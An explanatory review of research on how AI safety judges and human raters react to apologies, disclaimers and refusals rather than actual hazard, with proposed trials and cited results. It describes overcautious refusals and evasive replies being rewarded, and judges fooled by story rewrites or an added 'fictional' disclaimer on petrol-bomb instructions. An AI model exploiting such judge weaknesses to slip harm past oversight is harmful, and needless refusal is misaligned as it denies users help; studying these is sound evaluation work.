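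Safety signals can also make a judge stricter. With the disclaimer added, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly labelled as unsafe ten harmful replies it had previously missed, and no verdict changed in the other direction. A moralising sentence at the end had the same effect on 16 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts. A plausible reason is that a warning about dangerous or illegal content is evidence that the reply contains such content. Command R's bias against the apology may have a similar cause, but nobody has checked.

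The effect also depends on which model wrote the answer. The refusal sentence changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 39% of the replies from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama-2-7B, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If all four models began their harmful answers with that sentence, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B would appear to improve much more than the others.

These changes were mostly consistent. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on each edited reply and took the majority verdict, the rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Two human annotators also checked 100 changed verdicts from across the study and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten came from mistaken labels in the original benchmark. One annotator was an author of the paper, and the other labelled only 40 items.

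### The same answer as a story

Style can also affect a judge's verdict when an answer contains no apology or disclaimer. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. An annotator who hadn't seen the original labels agreed with them for 99–100% of the rewritten answers. Four models trained specifically to judge safety then assessed the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge called safe (the false negative rate).

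| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The largest rise is 0.24, for the HarmBench classifier on stories, where it missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers instead of 6. It also wrongly flagged fewer of the safe answers (14% instead of 22%), so the story style made it less likely to flag answers in general. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, flagged more safe stories as harmful.

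The human labels rule out large changes in hazard but not small ones. They record only whether an answer is harmful, and instructions told as a story could be harder to follow and still get the same label. The rewriting changes nearly every sentence, so it can't show which features of a story mislead the judge. Eiras and colleagues also found that adding harmless text to a harmful answer can cause some judges to miss the harm.

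### Larger judges and juries

Developers often choose the largest available model as a judge, but this only partly helps. In the win-rate test, the smaller model in four of the five families shifted more in response to the apology. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 10 points, compared with 4 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The exception was the GPT-4 family, whose three models all shifted by 12 points or more. Size made no clear difference when the judges compared copies of the same answer.

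Agreement with people is also a poor guide to a judge's robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority most often (71%), but its net win rate for the apology was 66. Command R Plus was the most robust judge, yet it tied for the lowest agreement (62%) with Command R, whose verdicts shifted strongly against the apology. Part of the disagreement with people arose because the instructions differed. When two answers were equally safe, the annotators were encouraged to pick the better one, while the judges had to call a tie.

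Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decide by majority vote. One jury contained the larger models, one the smaller models, and a third only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three for their agreement with people, their robustness and their opposite preferences about order. The third jury was the most robust, and all three juries agreed with people about as often as the best single judge (70–71%). But they chose the third jury's members using results from the same data, so it might do less well on other data.

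This jury still reacted to apologies, probably because two of its three judges favor them. The third, Command R Plus, nearly always calls a tie, so the apologetic copy wins when the other two both choose it. Its net win rates with those two were 46 and 66. If their choices were independent, both would pick the apologetic copy in roughly 30% of comparisons (0.46 × 0.66). A jury can cancel biases that point in opposite directions, as with order, but most of the judges tested prefer apologies.

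Judges can also share errors unrelated to apologies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with human labels on answers that four language models gave under five kinds of attack. The researchers balanced 2,746 of these answers so that guessing would be right half the time, and many of the judges' accuracy scores were close to 50%. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

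These accuracies are lower than a developer should expect on ordinary data, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful. That leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The finding that accuracy depends on the model and the attack is more useful than the accuracies themselves. A judge that performed well on last year's assistant may do worse on this year's just because the new one writes differently.

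### Asking a narrower question

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that developers ask judges whether an answer contains something specific, such as misinformation, instead of asking which answer is safer. For the toothache answer, the question could be whether it recommends more than eight tablets in 24 hours, which an apology does not affect. They also suggest letting judges reason before they answer, which their own instructions did not allow.

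The two GPT-4o mini rows in the earlier table offer some support for asking judges narrower questions. The refusal sentence changed 19.9% of the judge's verdicts under the general instructions, even though these told it to ignore tone and warned that an answer can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. It changed 1.7% under much shorter instructions, which asked only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content was present. The two sets of instructions also differ in length and wording, so the narrower question may not explain the whole difference.

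*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether judges' verdicts change when their instructions are reworded but keep the same meaning. Beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency, rewording changed 7.6% of verdicts for Gemini Flash and 3.6% for Claude Haiku, but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are well below the 18-point improvement for GPT-4o mini, though they come from different models and data.

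Redefining safety for a judge seems hard. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, definitions of safety that differed from the usual ones. The judges mostly kept applying their own standard of what is unsafe. Most of the tests had them judge users' requests, but the researchers report a similar pattern for assistants' answers. A developer who tells a judge that disclaimers don't count as safety should therefore check that the instruction works. Asking whether a dose exceeds a limit may be more reliable because the judge can answer without replacing its own standard of safety.

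### Judges released since 2024

All 11 judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study date from 2024 or earlier. Three of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were released in 2025. The refusal sentence had no effect beyond ordinary inconsistency on two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. It changed 8.3% of the correct verdicts of the third, Llama Guard 4, and nearly all of those verdicts changed on every repeat. A different opening, which claimed an educational purpose, changed 12.3%. Some judges are therefore robust, but a recent release date doesn't guarantee it. The general-purpose judges in Zhou and colleagues' study were also small or mid-sized models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

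*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, covers nine larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measures how often verdicts change when a judge repeats a task, when its prompt contains a random string, and when two opposing arguments swap places, but it doesn't test apologies. Each judge's average rate of change across these checks was between 2% and 9%, on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure of them.

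Consistency of this kind doesn't protect a judge from persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the nine, but under sustained challenges it abandoned its verdict 44% of the time. Some challenges contained no evidence, only a claim that other reviewers disagreed. A judge that only reads an answer doesn't face such challenges, so the figure can't be applied to apologies. Still, the result suggests that rerunning a judge on the same text can't replace testing it on altered text.

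In tests of general answer quality, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several of 12 biases. But no published study appears to have repeated the comparison of an answer with its apologetic copy on judges from 2025 and 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Zhou and colleagues spent less than $10 running all their judges.

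## What human raters reward

Most of the language-model judges tested so far prefer an answer with an apology to the same answer without one. People who rate everyday conversations seem to have the opposite preference. The main evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset for which 1,396 crowdworkers talked to 21 language models and rated their answers in late 2023. In a working paper, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers and found that those using the language of refusals and AI disclaimers got lower ratings.

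### Ratings within one conversation

Each participant held about six conversations. Some could be about anything, and others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared only answers from the same conversation, which share a rater and a prompt. A generous rater or an awkward question therefore raises or lowers all the ratings together and doesn't affect the comparison.

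The researchers measured 12 features of each answer, several of them by counting phrases from fixed lists. The list for refusals and disclaimers includes "as an AI", "I am sorry, but" and "I cannot provide". The list for caution includes "be careful", "risk", "seek professional advice" and "not a substitute". They then fitted this model:

rating = level of the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + adjustment for the model + adjustment for position on the screen + error

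Each weight is the change in rating, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. A standard deviation here is roughly the typical difference between answers in the same conversation.

| Feature | Rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | 0.16 |
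| Refusal or AI-disclaimer phrases | −2.14 | 0.20 |

The penalty for refusal and disclaimer phrases is clearly different from zero, but it is modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The average association for caution phrases is close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.4.

Models that refuse a lot may also be worse in other ways, which could explain the refusal penalty. Adjusting for the model should account for this, but later turns of the conversations allow a stricter check because participants there rated two answers from the same model. In those turns, the penalty kept its direction but fell to 0.81 points. The weight on length also fell, from 5.56 to 1.84, so the drop isn't specific to refusals. Both may have fallen because two answers from one model are more alike.

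Caution phrases were also almost unrelated to how safe an answer seemed. After each conversation, participants rated the safety of the answer they had liked best, and the standardised association between that rating and caution phrases was −0.01. The feature most closely associated with perceived safety was coherence (0.04), meaning the answer wasn't cut off, repetitive or garbled. But the favourite answers averaged 85 out of 100 for safety, which left little variation for any feature to explain. Chen and colleagues had no independent measure of hazard, so their data can't show whether caution phrases make a dangerous answer seem safer.

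### What the phrase lists mix together

A single list includes both refusal and disclaimer phrases. "I am sorry, but I cannot provide a dose" contains two of the listed phrases and "As an AI language model, I suggest one or two 500 mg tablets" contains one, but only the second response gives the reader a dose. People may dislike getting no answer and not mind disclaimers at all. The listed phrases were associated with lower perceived helpfulness, as one would expect if many of them came from refusals.

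The average penalty could occur even if people like disclaimers. Suppose a refusal lowers an answer's score by 10 points, a disclaimer raises it by 1 point, and a third of the answers with these phrases are refusals while the rest have only disclaimers. The average is (−10 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about −2.7.

The caution list has a similar problem. It includes "emergency" and "hotline", which often belong to protective information, along with "please be careful", which usually doesn't. It misses useful warnings such as "Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours", and neither list includes "I am not a doctor". An average near zero could therefore hide a reward for useful warnings and a penalty for empty ones. The data contain a faint hint of this. The weight on caution phrases rose by 0.49 points (standard error 0.16) for each standard deviation of prompt length, perhaps because people who describe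 their situation in detail get warnings that fit it. But this was one of 15 such interactions, some of which will look significant by chance.

The model also holds length fixed, so the penalty compares two answers of equal length, one of which uses some of its words for a disclaimer. In a counterfactual test, adding the disclaimer makes the answer longer. Since longer answers got higher ratings, the signal effect could be less negative than −2.14 or even positive. PRISM also capped the length of answers, which cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. In those answers, any opening disclaimer pushed out content at the end.

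Nobody assigned the phrases at random, so answers that contain them probably differ from the rest in other ways, and the other 11 features capture only part of that difference.

### Controversial topics and people who put safety first

The penalty for refusal and disclaimer phrases was 1.18 points smaller (standard error 0.42) in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations about anything. There must still have been some penalty on controversial topics, because otherwise the average penalty over all conversations would be less than the 2.14 points observed. The penalty may be smaller there because "I do not have personal opinions" is a more reasonable reply to a question about abortion than to a question about dinner.

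If people mark down disclaimers because they don't care much about safety, those who do care should mark them down less. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was that an AI's answers be safe and not risk harm, giving an average of 80.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The penalty shrank by 0.39 points (standard error 0.20) for each standard deviation of stated importance, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of pairings tested (p = 0.44).

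This test is weak and could have missed a real difference, but the difference would have to be much larger to change the conclusion. Someone who gave safety the full 100 was about 0.8 standard deviations above average, so their estimated penalty is about 1.8 points instead of 2.1. Even at the upper end of the interval, the penalty is still about 1.5 points.

People who put safety first gave relatively higher ratings to models whose answers other participants had considered safe (a coefficient of 0.88, standard error 0.27). The list of caution phrases appears to leave out most of what made those models seem safe.

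Chen and colleagues also estimate that the weight on refusal and disclaimer phrases varies across participants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points around the average of −2.14. If the weights follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of participants rewarded these phrases. The estimate depends on the statistical model, and the variation was indistinguishable from zero under a method with fewer assumptions. Still, a developer who recruits only a few raters could end up with a group that likes disclaimers.

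### Refusals in chat logs and experiments

Several studies look at refusals alone. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompt. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to recognise refusals and the reasons given for them. The classifier puts answers that carry a disclaimer but still attempt the task in a separate category.

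| Type of answer | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% |

Users preferred technical refusals more often than ethical ones, although both withhold the answer. They may therefore dislike being told that their request is improper, as well as not getting an answer. However, the prompts also differ, since a request for live football scores draws a technical refusal and a request for help with fraud draws an ethical one. Users responded more favorably to ethical refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

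Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chance to deal with the difference in prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. He compared how often users sent another message in each case, adjusting for the prompt's content and its risk rating from a moderation tool. He estimated the effect on conversations that actually got a refusal (the ATT). In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

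Continuing a conversation is an ambiguous sign of approval. Kireyev attributes the one sizeable positive estimate, an uncertain 8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, to users who kept retrying the refused request. Developers may also want users to give up after failing to get dangerous instructions.

Kireyev suggests using the same method for other features, including hedging. This would improve on PRISM, but it wouldn't hold the answer fixed. When a model happens to open with "As an AI", the words that follow probably become more cautious too, so the method would measure the combined effect of the disclaimer and any changes that accompany it.

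People consistently dislike refusals in controlled studies. Participants in the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reacted most negatively to direct refusals, and their reactions to partial compliance were the closest to their reactions to a full answer. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the intent of the person asking explained 0.04%. If this holds more widely, ordinary users hardly consider whether the person asking means harm when judging a reply.

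*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varied how often an assistant refused and whether it explained why. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with made-up ones and least with refusals. Explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, even though the assistant still withheld the answer. Since participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, their satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer is safe to follow.

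### Working out what annotators treat as unsafe

Ratings of overall quality can't reveal what people would say if someone asked them only about safety. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied annotators who label answers as safe or unsafe. They built a simple model of each annotator from the labels alone:

1. GPT-4o lists the safety-related concepts in a public dataset, BeaverTails. After merging similar ones, 483 remain, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
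2. A program marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average.
3. For each annotator, a statistical model learns how much each concept counts towards the label "unsafe".

In one version, with c equal to 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)), with every w at least 0

Another version learns rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions substances and ways of consuming them". On new BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, the two versions matched the labels of five language-model annotators 71–83% of the time.

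The model's weights can't be negative, so no concept can make a text look safer. Oesterling and colleagues chose this restriction because people call a text unsafe for what it contains, not for leaving out an unrelated topic. But if an annotator labels dangerous instructions as safe because they end with a disclaimer, the model can't represent the disclaimer's effect and can only treat the label as an error.

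The researchers took texts that a language-model annotator had labeled unsafe, asked GPT-4o to make the smallest edit that would change the simple model's prediction, and checked whether the annotator's label changed too. Many of the edits removed the hazard. In one, instructions for posting a bomb became instructions for posting a gift, but the original advice about safety precautions remained. That edit is close to a good test of the hazard effect.

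In another example, GPT-4o left the instructions for making a petrol bomb unchanged and added a closing note that called them fictional and told readers to obey the law. GPT-4o was also the annotator, and it changed its label from unsafe to safe. Oesterling and colleagues list this as a way their editor can fail, but it is also a small demonstration of a signal effect. Their count of changed labels therefore combines edits that removed a hazard with edits that only added a note. This is a single example with one model in both roles, and they don't report how often it happened.

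The researchers studied human annotators without these edits, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each rated the same 350 conversations and safety experts supplied reference labels. They compared the rules that described each annotator's labels with those that described the experts' labels. Some annotators called a harmless reply unsafe because the user's message was offensive, although their task was to judge the reply. Others objected when the assistant asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

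Another group of annotators called a reply unsafe when the assistant changed the subject instead of openly refusing or correcting the user, though the experts considered this safe. Changing the subject gives the user no more dangerous content than refusing does, so these annotators may have been rewarding the wording of a refusal. But Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' concern was reasonable, because a friendly change of subject can seem to accept what the user said. A counterfactual pair could help distinguish these explanations. If an annotator still prefers an open refusal when neither reply leaves a false or hateful claim unchallenged, the preference is probably for the wording.

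### Safety raters and ordinary users

PRISM's participants gave lower ratings to refusal language, while some DICES annotators wanted more of it. Anthropic's early crowdworkers also favored evasive replies when they compared answers for harmfulness. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the raters had different tasks.

People who write their own prompts want an answer and lose something when the assistant refuses, unlike safety raters who read other people's prompts. PRISM's participants rated answers to their own messages and were also paid crowdworkers, so pay doesn't distinguish the two groups. The groups are also asked different questions. An apology adds little to an answer's usefulness, but a rater asked which of two answers is safer may treat it as a sign of safety.

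Written guidelines can raise or lower the reward for safety signals. Anthropic's later instruction against evasive replies should reduce the reward for stock refusals, while a guideline that asks for "modesty" in medical advice would increase it. Guidelines can also supply knowledge. A rater whose guidelines state the official paracetamol limit can tell that twelve tablets a day is too many, which a user asking about the dose probably can't. Training raters should therefore increase the hazard effect, whatever it does to the signal effect. A narrow question may help even without much training. The annotator who relabelled restyled answers for Eiras and colleagues nearly always reached the original verdict.

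Guidelines work only if raters follow them, but some DICES annotators judged the user's message instead of the reply. In a counterfactual test, both versions of an answer follow the same prompt, so raters who react mainly to the prompt will give both versions nearly the same label. This will make both the signal effect and the hazard effect look smaller than they are.

Developers often combine data from different kinds of rater, and the combination can reward something that most of the raters dislike. In an invented example, 60% of the comparisons come from users and 40% from safety raters. When two answers differ only in a disclaimer, 45% of users and 70% of safety raters choose the version that has it. Overall, the disclaimer wins

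0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 55% of the time

A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to add about 0.2 points for the disclaimer, the gap that corresponds to a 55% preference rate in the Bradley–Terry formula.

In practice, safety raters usually see requests for help with crime, while users mostly see answers about recipes and essays. Because a reward model's input includes the prompt, it could learn to reward disclaimers in answers to dangerous requests and penalise them elsewhere. The signal effect might then average near zero across all prompts, even though it is large in the answers where it could hide a hazard. Testers should report the effect separately for hazardous and ordinary prompts, and developers should record which kind of rater produced each comparison.

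### A randomised trial with fixed answers

None of these studies added a disclaimer at random to a fixed hazardous answer and asked people to rate the result. A fairly simple trial could do this. Testers could write 100 everyday questions, answer each in the same four versions as in the paracetamol example, and have an expert check the answers. Each participant would see only one version of any answer, chosen at random, because seeing two side by side would reveal what the trial is about.

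Half of the participants would rate how likely someone is to come to harm by following the answer, and the other half would rate how good the answer is. Within each half, randomly chosen participants would first get a written safety guideline. All participants would come from the same pool, so any difference between those with and without the guideline would be due to the guideline and not to the kind of person who becomes a safety rater. Participants would read the answers as advice to someone else and get the correct information at the end.

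The usual formula for the number of ratings per version, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the 5% level, is

n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,090 ratings per version. This assumes a disclaimer has the same effect in every answer. If the effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the number rises to about 1,400, or 14 ratings for each version of each answer. Four versions then need 5,600 ratings, or 280 people rating 20 answers each. With two rating questions, each asked with and without the guideline, the trial needs 1,120 people.

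Smaller effects take many more ratings to detect. A 2-point difference would take about 4,800 ratings per version with 100 questions but about 2,900 with 300, so writing more questions can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. Detecting a 3-point difference between the signal effects of two groups, such as those with and without the guideline, takes about twice as many people in each group as detecting a 3-point effect within one group.

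Each hazardous answer could also have a version with neutral filler and one with a specific warning, the controls suggested earlier for the paracetamol answer. If people rate the version with the disclaimer to be as safe as the one with the specific warning, they are crediting the disclaimer with protection it doesn't provide.

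## Measuring hazard independently of the signals

Safety signals and lower hazard can both raise a model's safety score. If a scorer's two effects were the same in every answer, then

rise in average score = signal effect × increase in the share of answers with a signal + hazard effect × decrease in the share of hazardous answers

In the invented paracetamol scores, the average effects are 0.5 for the signal and 0.7 for the hazard. A rise of 0.35 in the average score could mean that the share of hazardous answers fell by 50 percentage points, or that this share didn't fall and the share with a disclaimer rose by 70 points.

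Models do differ this much. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health care from 41 models. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer such as "not a doctor" in 91% of its answers, while 21 others did so in fewer than 2%. At 0.5 points per disclaimer, that difference alone would put Qwen about 0.45 points ahead of those 21 models. Disclaimer use showed no clear pattern across model generations, so a developer can't assume that an old and a new version include disclaimers equally often.

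A tester who knows how much the safety signals changed the score can subtract that amount, but the remainder includes the effects of every other feature that the scorer happens to reward, such as triple spaces between words. To show that hazard fell, the tester needs a second measure, based on what an answer lets readers do or, better, on what they go on to do.

### Checking answers against a list

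The easiest such measure to create is a list of factual questions about the content. For the toothache question, the first item could be "What is the largest number of tablets a reader could take in 24 hours while following the answer?"

| Answer | Most tablets in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Correct dose, interval and daily maximum | 8 |
| Correct dose and interval, no maximum | 12 |
| Apology and disclaimer, then four tablets every four hours | 24 |
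| Refusal | No figure |

The refusal gets no figure because counting it as zero would make a model that refuses everything look perfect. Another item can record whether the answer is specific enough to act on.

An expert has to write the list once for each kind of question. A language model can then apply it to thousands of answers with little extra work, but the signals can influence the model's judgments, as they did with most of the judges tested earlier. One safeguard is to have the model copy out the dose and interval from each answer and have an ordinary program compare them with the limit.

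Signals can also enter through the list itself. In *Curbside Chatbots*, 95% of answers to patients and caregivers recommended seeing a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. A list item for that recommendation reflects who is asking at least as much as how hazardous the advice is, so testers should report it separately from the hazard items. A list also misses any hazard its author didn't think of.

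### Grading severity apart from refusal

Writing a list for every question is impractical when the prompts range from theft to hate speech, so OpenAI's researchers graded severity in general terms. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. It fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. Counting refusals would score the second reply as a success, though the user could get the information by rewording the request.

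The new method scores the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1, and the safety score is lower for more serious violations. In an invented example, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns 0.1, while a safe partial answer might earn 0.7.

The researchers used several separate language-model graders to evaluate answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. One decided whether an answer broke OpenAI's content policy. Another, which did not see the policy, rated the answer's potential harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on the harm's severity and likelihood. Neither rating depends on whether the answer refused. Another grader scored helpfulness, which the researchers averaged only over safe answers.

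The clearest result comes from 620 further prompts related to dangerous biology. Among the answers that broke the policy, 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking also broke the policy less often on these prompts, so it gave fewer answers with that level of harm. The lower share alone wouldn't prove this. If one model gives 10 unsafe answers, 4 of them serious, and the next gives 40, 6 of them serious, the serious share falls from 40% to 15% while the number of serious answers rises.

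GPT-5 Thinking and o3 differ in much more than safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The new method improved safety on ambiguous requests, left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, and again made the remaining failures less severe.

The severity grader is a better measure of hazard than a refusal count, but safety signals can still affect its grades. It estimates the likelihood of harm from the whole answer, and that estimate may fall when the answer tells people to consult a licensed professional. The new training encourages that kind of text, since it teaches the model to decline courteously, give a reason and suggest alternatives. Some of the drop in severity could therefore come from the wording. The paper doesn't report adding such wording to a fixed answer to see whether the grade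 changes.

Human reviewers gave some independent support. For each of 2,000 randomly chosen prompts, three to five people compared a pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy, and rated each answer from 0 to 3 strictly on the risk of enabling harm. They judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and gave GPT-5 Thinking the lowest rating half as often. For the two smaller models, the figures were 90% and 87%. Human review takes much more work than automatic grading, since 2,000 pairs require 6,000 to 10,000 readings. The reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks but weren't specialists in the harms they judged, and they also saw the courteous wording, which could have influenced their ratings.

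### A scale written by a clinician

Specialists can judge harms that ordinary reviewers would miss, such as a chatbot's failure to notice that someone is suicidal. Their time is expensive, so researchers may have a specialist write the rating scale and a language model apply it.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, did this to investigate a complaint. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models lacked its warmth. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. Three models each answered every message five times, producing 2,100 replies. A language-model judge then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions.

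| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundaries between person and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

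Empathy hardly changed, while crisis detection improved and advice safety declined. These differences are not visible in the weighted total. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, better crisis detection raises the total by 0.24 and lower advice safety lowers it by 0.08, but the overall change is too small to distinguish from chance.

Averages over a conversation hide even more. In one conversation with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged 6.76 over the ten replies but only 3.6 in the second and third, when the teenager was first disclosing the problem. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 on every reply. A failure during the first disclosure matters more than a good score at the end, though each figure rests on only five runs.

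The judge's empathy scores stayed flat as crisis detection rose, so warmth and crisis handling did not move together. If the protests reflect how warm the models felt to users, perceived warmth fell. But protesters are a poor sample of users, and Keeman and Keeman did not measure perceived warmth. They also tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, not the ChatGPT product that people were complaining about.

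The advice-safety scores show how an expert's scale can include a signal. The dimension covers both avoiding harmful advice and keeping to what a non-professional should say. GPT-4o scored highest, and the paper describes it as consistently sending users to their doctor. The newer models' lower scores could therefore mean that they gave more harmful advice, or that they gave reasonable advice with fewer referrals. Crisis detection has a similar weakness if the judge gives credit for a helpline number pasted into every reply.

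The researchers know that judges can reward apologetic wording. They argue that detailed scales reduce the problem, but they didn't test this or compare the judge with human experts. One of them also founded the company that makes the scoring platform. Rating all 2,100 replies would take one clinician 70 hours at two minutes each.

### What people achieve with a model's help

A trial can measure what readers do with an answer, which graders and experts can only predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The novices spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled a sensitive biological procedure.

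Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The assessors didn't know which group a result came from, so a model's wording could affect the outcome only by changing what a participant did, which would be a real effect. This makes the measure almost immune to the leaks described so far.

The result is evidence against a very large benefit for novices at that time. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. But nine successes in total are too few to rule out a benefit. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. If they had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36%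 chance of detecting the effect.

Other measurements from the trial weakly suggest a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial's results also don't extend to later models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, because people may get better at using the models and developers may build tools around them. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial didn't test a finished product's safeguards, and a null result in such a trial isn't evidence that refusals or warnings work.

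All this took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. Comparing two versions of a model could take far more. If 10% of novices succeeded with the old version and 5% with a safer one, a trial would need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Trials that measure people's decisions are much cheaper. The University of Oxford (2026) describes an experiment in which people read medical scenarios written by doctors and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Those with language models did no better than those who used online searches or their own judgment. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI-generated explanations to some of 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

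The trial proposed earlier for human raters could also measure decisions about the paracetamol answer, by asking participants how many tablets they would take over the next 24 hours. The doses would be hypothetical, but because the outcome is a number of tablets, a scorer's preference for apologies can't affect it. The trial would also show whether the disclaimer itself leads people to choose fewer tablets.

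### Do disclaimers change what readers do?

If they do, a generic disclaimer is partly protective, and a scorer that rewards it isn't entirely wrong. The most useful experiment so far is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In it, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen advice that was often wrong. For about a quarter of participants, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

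The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. Each cell compares people without and with the disclaimer.

| Task, and what counts as following the advice | Ignored bad advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: switching to the suggested answer | 44% → 56% (p = 0.05) | 66% → 71% (p = 0.2) |
| Beans: any move towards the suggestion | 15% → 22% (p = 0.1) | 91% → 91% (p = 0.4) |
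| Beans: moving more than halfway | 39% → 47% (p = 0.1) | 80% → 74% (p = 0.2) |
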